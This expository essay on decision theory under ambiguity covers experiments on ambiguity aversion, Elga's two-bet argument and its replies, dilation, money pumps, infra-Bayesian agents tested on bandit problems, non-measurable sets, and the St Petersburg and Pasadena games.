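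The main analysis excluded 20 participants who made a clearly inferior choice at one end of the list. Of the remaining 35, 23% never used the random device, 29% used it once and 48% used it at least twice. Most of those who used it repeatedly did so in consecutive choices, as would be expected if they held a range of beliefs. The results were similar when all participants were included.

Cettolin and Riedl tested several other explanations. If people used the device because the options were nearly equal in value, they should also have used it when choosing between a lottery and a certain €7.50. In an experiment with 50 new participants, 90% of the 40 who remained after exclusions used it at most once. Insensitivity to small changes in probability could also produce repeated use, but only 3 of the 17 repeat users in the first experiment were insensitive enough. A third experiment, with 53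 people, raised Urn B's prize to €20. If the gap came from beliefs, this should move it to higher chances of winning from Urn A, and participants did use the device significantly more often at 55% and 60%. They also used it more often overall, as predicted, but that difference was not statistically significant.

These tests don't rule out that people have complete preferences and like to randomise. Maxmin can't explain repeated use, but some more general theories with complete preferences can. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) added an experiment to separate the two explanations. About half of all participants again showed the unusual pattern. Of these, about half behaved as incomplete preferences predict, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations. The evidence therefore points specifically to incomplete beliefs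 in only about a quarter of all participants.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, collected more information from each person. Their 218 subjects bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could mix the two bets. They also gave a number or an interval for the chance of winning the same prize that they considered equivalent to each bet. Subjects mixed in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of these cases, and a very general class of complete preferences that favour hedging could explain another 38%. Neither explanation fitted the remaining 30%.

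The same data can be used to compare maxmin with Bewley's rule. For Ellsberg's black ticket and a ticket on "not black", maxmin gives single values of 0 and 1/3, while Bewley's rule gives the intervals from 0 to 2/3 and from 1/3 to 1. These intervals mirror each other around one half, so their four end points average one half. In rounds where subjects stated an interval, only about 10% of answers fitted a class of theories that includes maxmin, while 51% had end points averaging between 0.49 and 0.51. This favours Bewley, but only weakly confirms the predicted mirroring, because end points can average one half even when the intervals don't mirror each other. Halevy and colleagues also had to replace inertia with randomising, since their subjects had no status quo, and they warn that they did not design the experiment to test Bewley's theory.

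### The case for a single probability

A defender of Savage can accept all of these findings and still consider the behaviour a mistake. Nothing in Ellsberg's description favours black over yellow, so the agent could set *b* at 1/3. Red and black would then be equally good, as would the other two tickets, and an extra dollar on either ticket in a pair would make it the better choice.

*Randomize at your own Risk* recalls Howard Raiffa's 1961 argument that a randomising device can turn ambiguity into risk. We can apply it to Ellsberg's tickets by letting a fair coin decide which of the two choices counts. Someone with the common preferences gets red on heads and black-or-yellow on tails. Someone who chose the opposite way gets black on heads and red-or-yellow on tails. Whatever colour is drawn, each has a 50% chance of $100, so the first person does no better than the second, despite getting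 the ticket they prefer on both heads and tails.

A maxmin agent can reply that the two plans are equally good, since both have a lowest value of 50. Strict preferences on each side of the coin imply a strict preference for the whole plan only under independence, which this agent rejects. The reply is consistent, but the agent is then indifferent between the plans before the toss and strictly prefers one once the coin has landed. Subjects are in a similar position in experiments that pay for one randomly chosen decision.

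Another defence is that people who choose the known chances suspect a trick. Someone who offers a bet on an urn they filled may have rigged it in their own favour. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argue that people apply habits suited to such situations, and that a model of this suspicion with precise probabilities can produce Ellsberg's choices. Suspicion is a less plausible explanation in Cettolin and Riedl's experiment, where participants picked their own winning colour and someone with no stake in the result filled the urn. When both urns should have offered an even chance, most of those who chose an urn still took the one with known proportions.

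The philosopher Mark Kaplan objects to the demand for a single probability even as an ideal, because someone who meets it is "not giving evidence its due". On this view, if the evidence does not supply a precise probability, unlimited computing power and perfect self-knowledge would not supply one either. The symmetry between black and yellow suggests a number, but many practical questions have no such symmetry. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a policy-maker who accepts Savage's axioms and so learns that they should have a probability for two degrees of warming, but not what it should be. They can choose any value that the evidence allows, and no expert could prove them wrong, but they couldn't convince anyone who had chosen a different value.

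## Two bets on the same event: acting over time on imprecise beliefs

One can accept that the evidence often supports no single probability and still object that an agent without one will make bad decisions. Elga (2010) makes this objection in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, using two bets on an event H, such as rain tomorrow. The agent hears about both bets in advance, decides on bet A, and then immediately decides on bet B. The agent learns nothing about H in between, cares only about money, and values every dollar equally.

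| Choice | If H | If not H | Expected gain when H has probability *p* | Range for *p* from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only A | −$10 | +$15 | 15 − 25*p* | −5 to 12.5 |
| Accept only B | +$15 | −$10 | 25*p* − 10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent with a precise probability for the event will accept A if that probability is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so they will always accept at least one bet. But if the agent's credal set runs from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet on its own has a positive expected gain under some probability functions in the set and a negative one under others. The agent may therefore refuse A and then B, and end up with nothing when accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational, but admits he has no further argument for that judgement.

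If the agent chose among all four rows at once, maximality would rule out refusing both bets, because accepting both is better under every function. As with the fruit swaps, the problem arises because the agent chooses in two steps.

### The rules Elga rejects

A defender of imprecise beliefs needs a rule that forbids refusing both bets but still leaves some choices open. Maximality and E-admissibility, applied to one bet at a time, are too permissive. The midpoint rule is too strict. It treats the range from 0.1 to 0.8 as a probability of 0.45, so a ticket that pays $100 on H is worth exactly $45. It is hard to see how evidence that does not support a probability of exactly 45% could support such an exact price.

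Elga considers three rules that make the second choice depend on the first:

- **Narrowing.** Refusing A removes the functions that favour accepting it, which leaves a range from 0.6 to 0.8. B then has an expected gain of at least $5, so the agent accepts it.
- **Planning.** The agent's beliefs stay the same, but on refusing A they form a plan to accept B, and they carry it out.
- **Sequence.** Each refusal is permissible, but the sequence of two refusals is not.

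Narrowing makes the agent's choices count as evidence. Someone who was unsure about rain and put on a suede jacket would have to become confident that the day will be dry, even though their choice of jacket gives them no evidence about the weather.

Elga argues against the other two rules, planning and sequence, by comparing two situations. In one, Sally has refused A and is now offered B. In the other, she is only ever offered B. Her beliefs and the amounts she can win or lose are the same in both. Elga argues that, because Sally cares only about money, the same choices must be rational for her in both situations. But the two rules allow her to refuse B only if she wasn't offered A first.

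This is the separability principle that Gustafsson used against incomplete preferences, and the sequence rule closely resembles Thornley's Caprice. Anyone who rejected separability in the fruit case can also reject it here and keep their imprecise beliefs. Several philosophers have instead looked for a rule that is consistent with separability and still forbids refusing both bets.

### Looking ahead to the second bet

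Chandler argues in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that maxmin expected utility is such a rule, as long as the agent predicts their own later choice. If they have accepted A, they would accept B, because the two bets together guarantee $5, while A alone has a lowest expected gain of −$5. If they have refused A, they would also refuse B, because its lowest expected gain is −$7.50. The first decision is therefore between $5 for certain and nothing, so the agent accepts both bets.

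This reasoning is compatible with separability, because Sally refuses B whether she has refused A or was never offered it. She accepts B only if she holds A, because the two bets then hedge each other.

Chandler's proof covers every range of probabilities, but it assumes the agent knows their own credal set, remembers their first choice, and is certain that they will choose rationally and keep the same beliefs about H. Even under these conditions, E-admissibility and maximality still permit refusing both bets. The two bets are therefore an objection to some rules for imprecise beliefs, but not to all. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepted the point about maxmin but noted that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

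Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a more permissive rule. A sequence of choices is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the agent's set. Accepting only A, accepting only B and accepting both are all admissible, but refusing both is not. The agent knows that they might later accept or refuse B. If they accept A now, the sequence will be admissible either way, whereas if they refuse A, they might end up refusing both. When one choice guarantees an admissible sequence and the other does not, Sud's rule requires the agent to make the choice that does. When there is only one bet, the rule reduces to E-admissibility.

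Sud proved that this works for any finite series of choices between two bets on the same proposition. He then repaired Elga's argument with a game show that offers three options at each step. The contestant opens Door 1, 2 or 3, then Door 4, 5 or 6, and keeps the total of the two prizes, which depends on a proposition *q*. Each cell below gives the total if *q* is true, then the total if *q* is false.

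| First door | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | $13 or $1 | $5 or $9 | $11 or $7 |
| Door 2 | $9 or $6 | $1 or $14 | $7 or $12 |
| Door 3 | $12 or $3 | $4 or $11 | $10 or $9 |

Suppose the contestant's probability for *q* can be anything from 0 to 1. Each of the last three doors is then best for some probability in that range, so the contestant might open any of them at the second step. Whichever door they open first, they might therefore end up with a pair of doors that pays less than another pair, whether or not *q* is true. Door 1 then Door 5 pays less than Door 2 then Door 6, Door 2 then Door 4 pays less than Door 1 then Door 6, and Door 3 then Door 5 pays less than Door 2 then Door 6.

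The game show defeats permissive rules that look ahead, but not maxmin. A maxmin agent would choose Door 6 second whatever they had chosen first. They would foresee this, so they would start with Door 3 and be sure of at least $9.

### Whether agents can predict themselves

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to the assumption that the agent can predict their second choice. Suppose you have no precise probability for rain in London at midday on some distant date, and someone offers you a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if it rains. You might buy it or refuse it on a whim, and you could easily have done the opposite with the same evidence and preferences. Mahtani takes this instability to be characteristic of imprecise beliefs. Bet B amounts to paying 40 cents for each dollar returned if H is true, and 0.4 is well inside the agent's probability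 range for H, which runs from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone who has refused A should therefore be unable to predict whether they will accept B.

On this view, a good rule must allow for unstable betting in general and explain why it stops when the two bets come together. Maxmin explains why it stops, but only because it rules out unstable betting in general. Mahtani thinks the planning and sequence rules could do both, if an agent only sometimes has to treat several choices as one plan, but they still face Elga's objection about Sally. Sud's rule also seems to do well with two bets, because the agent needs to know only that they might refuse B, not whether they will.

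Elga's position also has a problem. If rational agents always have precise probabilities and bet accordingly, then the ordinary wavering over the rain ticket is irrational. Elga could reply that people merely fall short of an ideal. But Mahtani points out that refusing both bets is foolish in the everyday sense, and a theory of ideal agents doesn't explain why ordinary people who waver over single bets would avoid refusing both.

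Mahtani's objection is strongest when applied to people. An engineer could build an agent that always follows maxmin and accurately models its own rule, and that agent could predict its second choice.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reject Elga's premise instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that permit refusing both bets but do not require it. They also point out that a similar argument would prove that no two goods are incommensurable, which would make the career chooser irrational too. This comparison will not persuade anyone who already accepts Gustafsson's argument for completeness, but it shows everyone else that the two bets add little to the general problem of making a series of choices with preferential gaps.

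### News that makes beliefs less precise

In Elga's case, the agent learns nothing between the two bets. New information creates another problem for imprecise beliefs, called dilation, in which learning something makes a precise probability imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a puzzle from Roger White.

Let X be a proposition you know nothing about, so that its probability *x* could be anything from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. The friend paints the coin so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with "X" facing up.

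You have now learnt that the coin landed heads if and only if X is true. Before the toss, the probability of heads and X was ½*x*, and the probability of tails and not X was ½(1 − *x*). These add up to ½, so the probability of heads given what you have seen is ½*x* divided by ½, which is *x*. Your probability for heads was exactly one half and now covers the whole range from 0 to 1, because *x* does. If "not X" had landed facing up, your probability for heads would have been 1 − *x*, which covers the same range.

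White takes this as evidence against imprecise beliefs. You knew before looking that you would end up with the full range whichever side you saw, so it seems that you should have had that range already. One reply is that the two possible later states of belief differ, even though they have the same range. After you see "X", the functions that make X likely also make heads likely, and after you see "not X", those same functions make heads unlikely. Averaged over the two outcomes, each function's later probability for heads is ½*x* + ½(1 − *x*), or one half, which equals its present probability. The range alone leaves out this link between X and heads, just as the separate ranges for black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn left out a constraint.

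This reply defends the beliefs, but dilation still affects decisions. Suppose a maxmin agent can take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Before the agent looks at the coin, the bet's expected gain is $2.50 under every probability function. After they look, its lowest expected gain is −$10, so they would refuse it. An agent who foresees this would pay any amount up to $2.50 not to see the coin. For an agent with precise probabilities, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, a result the encyclopedia credits to I. J. Good.

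### A money pump for ambiguity aversion

*Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* (Elga and Gustafsson, 2026) bases a more general argument on paying to avoid news. Suppose there are four tickets with the same prize: one wins if a fair coin lands heads, one if it lands tails, one if there is life on other planets, and one if there is not. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers the heads ticket to the life ticket, and the tails ticket to the no-life ticket.

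The agent will learn whether the coin "matches", which means that it landed heads and there is life, or tails and there is none. At least one of their two preferences will then disappear whatever they learn:

1. If the coin matches, the heads and life tickets win or lose together, so the agent has no preference between them. The same is true of the tails and no-life tickets.
2. If the coin does not match, the life ticket wins exactly when the tails ticket does, and the no-life ticket wins exactly when the heads ticket does.
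3. If the agent would not prefer heads to tails at that point, they would not prefer the heads ticket to the life ticket either. Their first preference disappears.
4. If they would prefer heads to tails, they would also prefer the no-life ticket to the tails ticket. Their second preference disappears.

Suppose the first preference is the one that disappears, and the agent starts with a heads ticket that carries a one-penny fee. They can pay a second penny to keep this ticket and receive no news. If they don't pay, they learn whether the coin matches and can then swap the ticket for a life ticket with no fee. By then they will consider the life ticket at least as good as a heads ticket with no fee, so they will prefer it to the ticket they hold and will swap. But at the start they prefer even a heads ticket with a two-penny fee to the life ticket. They therefore pay the second penny, although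 they could have kept the original ticket by refusing both offers.

The argument does not assume that the agent has a credal set or satisfies Savage's axioms, so it could apply to theories that nobody has yet proposed. It also works for agents who prefer ambiguous bets. It does assume that:

- the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, both before and after the news, and their ranking of outcomes stays the same;
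- once the agent has learnt something, only the states compatible with it affect their preferences, a condition called Learning Elimination;
- a small enough penalty makes any option slightly worse without reversing a strict preference;
- the agent looks ahead and knows that they will choose rationally at any point they can reach by rational choices.

A variant works against naive and myopic agents, who trade a slightly improved life ticket for a heads ticket and then trade that for a plain life ticket. The argument doesn't cover agents who resolutely follow a plan, or agents who follow Bewley's rule, because the latter have incomplete preferences. For the latter, Elga and Gustafsson refer to Gustafsson's earlier money pumps, which depend on separability. They also acknowledge that it takes further argument to show that exploitable agents are irrational.

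Maxmin therefore passes Elga's test with two bets but fails this one if the agent updates each function in the credal set in the ordinary way and then applies maxmin to the updated set. Most defenders of ambiguity aversion would find Learning Elimination harmless. If a lottery has ruled out every number except 5 and 18, for example, it seems pointless to ask what a ticket would have paid on 7.

### Keeping account of what did not happen

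Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, drops that assumption. It is a theory of learning and choice for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment, a situation its developers expect advanced AI systems to face. The agent ranks plans by their lowest expected value over a set, as in maxmin, but updates the set differently.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe a simple version. Each member of the set is a pair (*λμ*, *b*), where *μ* is a probability measure over possible histories, *λ* is a scale factor and *b* is an offset. Each pair gives a plan with return *f* the value *λ*E*_μ*[*f*] + *b*. When the agent makes an observation, it restricts each measure to the histories that fit and adds to *b* the value the plan would have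 earned in the other histories. It then shifts and rescales all the pairs in the same way, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged.

White's coin shows the effect. Suppose the agent has $10, so the bet on heads leaves it with $25 or nothing, and it plans to take that bet whichever side faces up. It sees "X", which had a probability of ½.

| Choice after seeing "X" | Value on this branch | Offset from the other branch | Lowest total |
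|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 12.5*x* | 12.5(1 − *x*) | 12.5 |
| Refuse | 5 | 12.5(1 − *x*) | 5 |

The agent bets, as it planned to, because the offset acts as a hedge, much as holding bet A makes bet B safe. It has no reason to pay to avoid seeing the coin. An ordinary maxmin agent would refuse the bet because it would look only at the current branch, where betting could be worth nothing.

The agent's preferences depend on histories it has already ruled out, so it violates Learning Elimination and the proof of the 2026 money pump does not apply to it. The theory resembles resolute choice in this respect, and it faces Elga's question about Sally: why should an agent that knows "X" landed facing up care what it would have won otherwise? The best answer is that a plan made this way has a higher guaranteed value at the start. Someone who thinks only the remaining options matter will not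 accept that answer.

### Testing infra-Bayesian agents

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind for reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. Most of their tests were bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, each with its own chance of a reward. They measured regret, which is how much less the agent can expect to earn than the best policy for the true environment would. When they gave the agent a single measure and no ambiguity, it behaved exactly like a standard Bayesian agent in all four environments tested.

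In the first test with ambiguity, an unknown process reset each arm's chance of reward at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret can reach 0.3 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm. But the Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme combination of the two chances. Aryal and colleagues say that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have pulled the second arm.

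They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will leave a visible $1 behind. The agent took only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the optimal policy. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this tests how it handles an environment that responds to its policy, not how it handles imprecise beliefs.

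The most informative test had a trap. One arm paid off 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior probability that the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent treated that question as ambiguous. These are the results for agents that always chose the arm they currently valued most:

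| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random, hardly helped when the prior was wrong. The catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

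The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian whose prior was badly wrong, but no better than one whose prior was right. Its caution hurt its performance in mostly safe worlds, where its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's and equalled the regret from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The median doesn't reflect the rare disasters, but including them doesn't reverse the comparison. Pulling the trapped arm every time has an expected regret of 960, so risky worlds that make up 1% of the total would add only about 10 to the Bayesian agent's average regret.

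All of these problems are stateless, meaning the agent's choices do not change the situation it faces next. Planning over several steps remains future work. The experiments therefore compare worst-case choice with ordinary Bayesian choice, but they barely test whether the agent keeps to its plan as it learns, which is how it avoids the money pump.

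## Events with no probability and gambles with no expected value

With Ellsberg's urn, the agent has too many candidate probabilities for one event. An event can also have no probability, because no probability function with the required properties can assign it one. Separately, a gamble can have no expected value even when every outcome has an exact probability and utility.

### A set of points with no probability

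Imagine a fair spinner that stops at a random point on a circle. Fairness means that rotating a set of points doesn't change its probability, so any arc that covers a quarter of the circle has a probability of 1/4. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali described a set for which this breaks down. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Vitali Sets* gives the construction:

1. Sort the points into families. Two points belong to the same family if a rational fraction of a full turn, such as 1/2 or 3/7, takes one to the other.
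2. Pick one point from each family, and call the set of chosen points V.
3. For every rational fraction of a turn, make a copy of V by rotating it that far.

Every point on the circle lies in exactly one copy, because exactly one of these rotations moves the chosen point of its family onto it. We can number the infinitely many copies 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can the rational numbers. If V has a probability, every copy has the same one, because the spin is fair. The copies' probabilities then add up to zero if that probability is zero, and to infinity if it is positive. But they should add up to 1, since the pointer has to stop somewhere, so V has no probability.

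Besides fairness, the proof assumes countable additivity, which lets us add up the probabilities of an infinite numbered list of mutually exclusive events. It also uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that V exists although no rule determines which points to pick. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, stresses how much depends on this axiom. In 1970 Robert Solovay proved, with a mild extra assumption about very large infinities, that a weaker axiom of choice is consistent with every set of points on the line having a measure.

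#### Leaving the set out

The standard response is to assign probabilities only to measurable sets, which are roughly those we can build from arcs in a countable number of steps. Li defends this with the example of a lamp that may light up when the pointer stops in certain places. Leaving out too many sets can be a mistake. If the lamp lights on the first eighth of the circle and we consider only whole quarters, then when our best hypothesis predicts light, it will be wrong about half the time. But testing whether the lamp lights on V would require checking whether the pointer had stopped in V. Li argues that nobody could do this, because nobody can construct V.

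Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, object that any set is surely at least as likely as each of its subsets, whether or not the sets are measurable. Forecasters assume rain is at least as likely as heavy rain without checking that either event is measurable.

#### Using a range

Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne argue in *Non-Measurability, Imprecise Credences, and Imprecise Chances* that an imprecise probability is much better than none. A set's inner measure is the largest probability of any measurable set inside it, and its outer measure is the smallest probability of any measurable set that contains it. They use these two numbers as the ends of the set's probability range. V has an inner measure of 0, because any part of it with positive probability would have infinitely many separate copies with the same probability, and these would add up to more than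 1. Its outer measure is positive and depends on which points we picked.

This range doesn't come from a credal set, since no single function could be fair, countably additive and defined on V. As a result, it lacks a property that credal sets have. Thong (2023), in *Consequences of Assigning Non-Measurable Sets Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that in three dimensions the proposal violates either transitivity or additivity, the principle that adding the same separate event to two others doesn't change which is more likely. Goodsell and Nebel proved that additivity has to go, using a theorem about the surface of a sphere. We can divide the surface into four pieces, A, B, C and D, such that B is a rotation of B, C and D together, and C is a rotation of A, B and C together. If rotation never changes how likely a set is, then:

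1. B is exactly as likely as B, C and D together. Adding A to both sides makes A and B together as likely as the whole sphere, so C and D together are as likely as the impossible event.
2. C is exactly as likely as A, B and C together. Adding D to both sides makes C and D together as likely as the whole sphere.

The whole sphere would then be as likely as the impossible event. Isaacs and colleagues avoid this result by assigning each piece the range from 0 to 1, so that all four count as equally likely, but they must give up additivity. Goodsell and Nebel point out that anyone willing to give up additivity could assign a single number instead, such as the outer measure, so the argument for ranges is incomplete.

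Dorr, in *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, objects that someone who adopts these ranges would learn badly from evidence. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two spinners you get. One lights its lamp when it lands in a particular third of the circle, the other when it lands in a set with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1. In thirty spins the lamp lights ten times. Dorr thinks you should obviously become more confident that you have the first spinner. But on the second spinner, the probability of the exact sequence you saw ranges from 0 to 1. If you update across that range, your probability for the first spinner widens from one half to everything between about five in a billion and 1. This is dilation, as with White's painted coin, and here it happens despite good evidence for the first spinner.

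#### Adding up only finitely many events

Savage's theorem gives every set of states a probability, but it guarantees additivity only for finitely many events at a time. Li notes that some fair, finitely additive functions assign a value to every set of points on a line, and the same is true of a circle, so the spinner can have such a function too. It must give V a probability of zero, since the probabilities of any finite number of equally likely copies can't add up to more than 1. The pointer is then certain to stop in one of the copies, although each copy has a probability of zero.

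This has the awkward consequence that an agent who maximises expected value may see no advantage in taking a free ticket that always pays something. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the pointer stops in copy 1, 50 cents in copy 2, a third of a dollar in copy 3, and so on. For any positive amount, only finitely many copies pay more, so the probability of receiving more than that amount is zero. The ticket's expected value is therefore zero.

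Requiring only finite additivity doesn't solve the problem on the sphere, because the argument about the four pieces adds only a few events. An agent with a probability for every set of points on the sphere must treat some sets as more likely than their own rotations. Savage's axioms allow this, and Goodsell and Nebel recommend it. They cite a gamble devised by Alexander Pruss, which requires a series of prizes with no best or worst. Rotating the gamble by a certain angle improves the prize at every point on the sphere except two. If rotation makes no difference to likelihood, the rotated gamble should be no better than the original, but it is hard to deny that it is better.

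A weaker symmetry principle requires only that if X is more likely than Y, it remains so when we rotate both. Given additivity and some other plausible axioms, this implies that some pairs of sets have no ranking by likelihood. That would support incomplete beliefs, but Goodsell and Nebel reject the principle because it conflicts with everyday judgements about likelihood. They accept that every view of these sets has strange consequences. Li's point makes these consequences matter less in practice, since nobody could settle a bet on V.

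### Payoffs that add up to any number

The St Petersburg game has no finite expected value. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss *n*, you receive $2ⁿ. That result has probability 1/2ⁿ, so it adds 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected payoff. There are infinitely many possible results, so the sum is infinite. An agent who values every dollar equally should therefore pay any finite price to play, even though the game pays $4 or less three times out of four. Daniel Bernoulli published the problem in 1738. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25.

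Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in 2004. It uses the same coin tosses, but the payoff is (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/*n*, so gains alternate with losses.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Contribution to the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −$2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $2.67 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4 | −1/4 |
| *n* | 1/2ⁿ | (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/*n* | (−1)ⁿ⁻¹/*n* |

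In this order, the contributions add up to 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which equals the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. If we instead take two gains for every loss, the same numbers add up to 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 + …, or about 1.04.

We can reach any other total too. To get 2, we add gains until the running total passes 2, which takes eight gains (1 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 2.02). Then we subtract 1/2, add gains until the total passes 2 again, subtract 1/4, and so on. We can always continue, because the gains alone add up to infinity, as do the losses. Every contribution is eventually used once, and the total settles on 2 because the contributions shrink towards zero.

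We could run the same gamble by drawing one random number and looking up the payoff in a table whose rows are in an arbitrary order, so the order of the tosses is no reason to favour 0.69. The expected value is therefore undefined. This is worse than being infinite, because expected-value theory cannot rank the game against refusing to play, or even count it as exactly as good as an identical game.

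### What the repairs recover

One repair is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose extra money stops mattering above $2²⁰, or about $1 million. The first twenty results of the St Petersburg game contribute 1 each and all the rest together contribute 1, so the game is worth $21. If the limit is $2³⁰, or about $1 billion, the game is worth $31. With limits on both gains and losses, every gamble has a definite expected utility, including the Pasadena game.

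Even if each extra dollar matters less than the last, someone can design a game whose prizes double in utility instead of in dollars, as long as utility has no upper limit. A limit is plausible for one person's enjoyment of money, but less so for the value of saving lives, because it would mean that beyond some number, saving another million lives counts for almost nothing. Savage's theory, like most axiomatic theories of this kind, leads to bounded utility when extended to infinite games. The online post *utility need not be bounded* treats this as a defect in how these theories handle such games and modifies Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility.

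Easwaran, in *Strong and weak expectations*, keeps utility unbounded and considers what happens over many plays. A game has a weak expectation of *v* if, for any margin, however small, the probability that the average payoff is within that margin of *v* approaches 1 as the number of plays grows. For the Pasadena game, *v* is about 0.69. However, someone offered a single play may not care about the average over a million plays. Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. Bartha (2016), in *Making Do Without Expectations*, notes that some similar games have no weak expectation.

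Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008) compares games by the expected difference in their payoffs instead of valuing each game separately. The Pasadena and Altadena games both have undefined expected values, but if the same coin tosses determine both payoffs, Altadena pays $1 more in every state. The expected difference is therefore $1, so Altadena is better.

*Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover 2008) reports a proof by Terrence Fine that the standard axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. An agent could therefore satisfy the axioms and still value Pasadena above Altadena, even though it may seem obvious that Altadena is better.

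Colyvan's method stops working if each game has its own coin, because the difference between the payoffs then varies from state to state and its expected value is undefined. In *Difference Minimizing Theory*, Meacham solves this by ordering each game's outcomes from worst to best and comparing those at the same position. Altadena's outcome is then $1 better at every position, whichever coins the games use. Stochastic dominance, which decided Hare's puzzle of the two boxes, gives the same ranking.

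Dominance also has a surprising result. Suppose you can play the St Petersburg game, or play it and then toss a second coin for double or nothing. The second option pays nothing half the time, and otherwise pays $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on. The plain game has the same chances of $4, $8 and every larger prize, but pays $2 in the half of cases where the other pays nothing. Dominance therefore favours the plain game, and Meacham's method puts the difference at $1, even though double or nothing is a fair bet once you know what you have won.

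A further puzzle arises if you can also choose the opposite bet, which doubles your winnings when the second coin lands tails. The plain game is $1 better than each bet. But in every state, one bet pays twice as much as the plain game and the other pays nothing, so their average payoff equals the plain game's. The average of the two bets is therefore worth $1 more than either bet. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane extended Bruno de Finetti's theory of coherent prices to such unbounded gambles, and found that it rules out indifference between some gambles that have the same chances of the same payoffs. Meacham keeps dominance and concludes that some principles about fair bets and averages hold only when there are finitely many possibilities.

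The table shows which option ranks higher under each repair, with an infinite value counted as higher than any finite one. "Open" means the repair gives no ranking.

| Comparison | Bounded utility | Weak expectations | Relative expectations | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altadena or Pasadena, same coin | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| Altadena or Pasadena, different coins | Altadena | Altadena | Open | Altadena |
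| Pasadena or nothing | Depends on the utility function | Pasadena | Open | Open |
| St Petersburg or $25 | Depends on the utility function | St Petersburg | St Petersburg | Open |
| St Petersburg or double or nothing | St Petersburg | Open | Open | St Petersburg |

An agent who accepts only relative expectations and dominance has a preferential gap between playing the Pasadena game and receiving nothing. The gap passes the sweetening test, because adding a dollar to every payoff gives the Altadena game, which is better than Pasadena but still unranked against receiving nothing. This agent has an exact utility for every outcome, unlike the person choosing between law and the clarinet, and an exact probability for every outcome, unlike someone facing Ellsberg's urn.

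### When the whole future is the gamble

If a plan gives even a tiny probability to the Pasadena game, the plan's expected value is undefined, so this coin game matters even though its unlimited prizes are physically unrealistic. Wilkinson argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that real moral choices have the same problem. Suppose civilisation spreads into clusters so far apart that no disaster can reach them all, and each cluster is at least as likely to found another as to die out. The expected number of years lived across all clusters is then infinite, even though the actual number will be finite. If those years might be good or bad on average, the expected value of the future is undefined, as it is for the Pasadena game.

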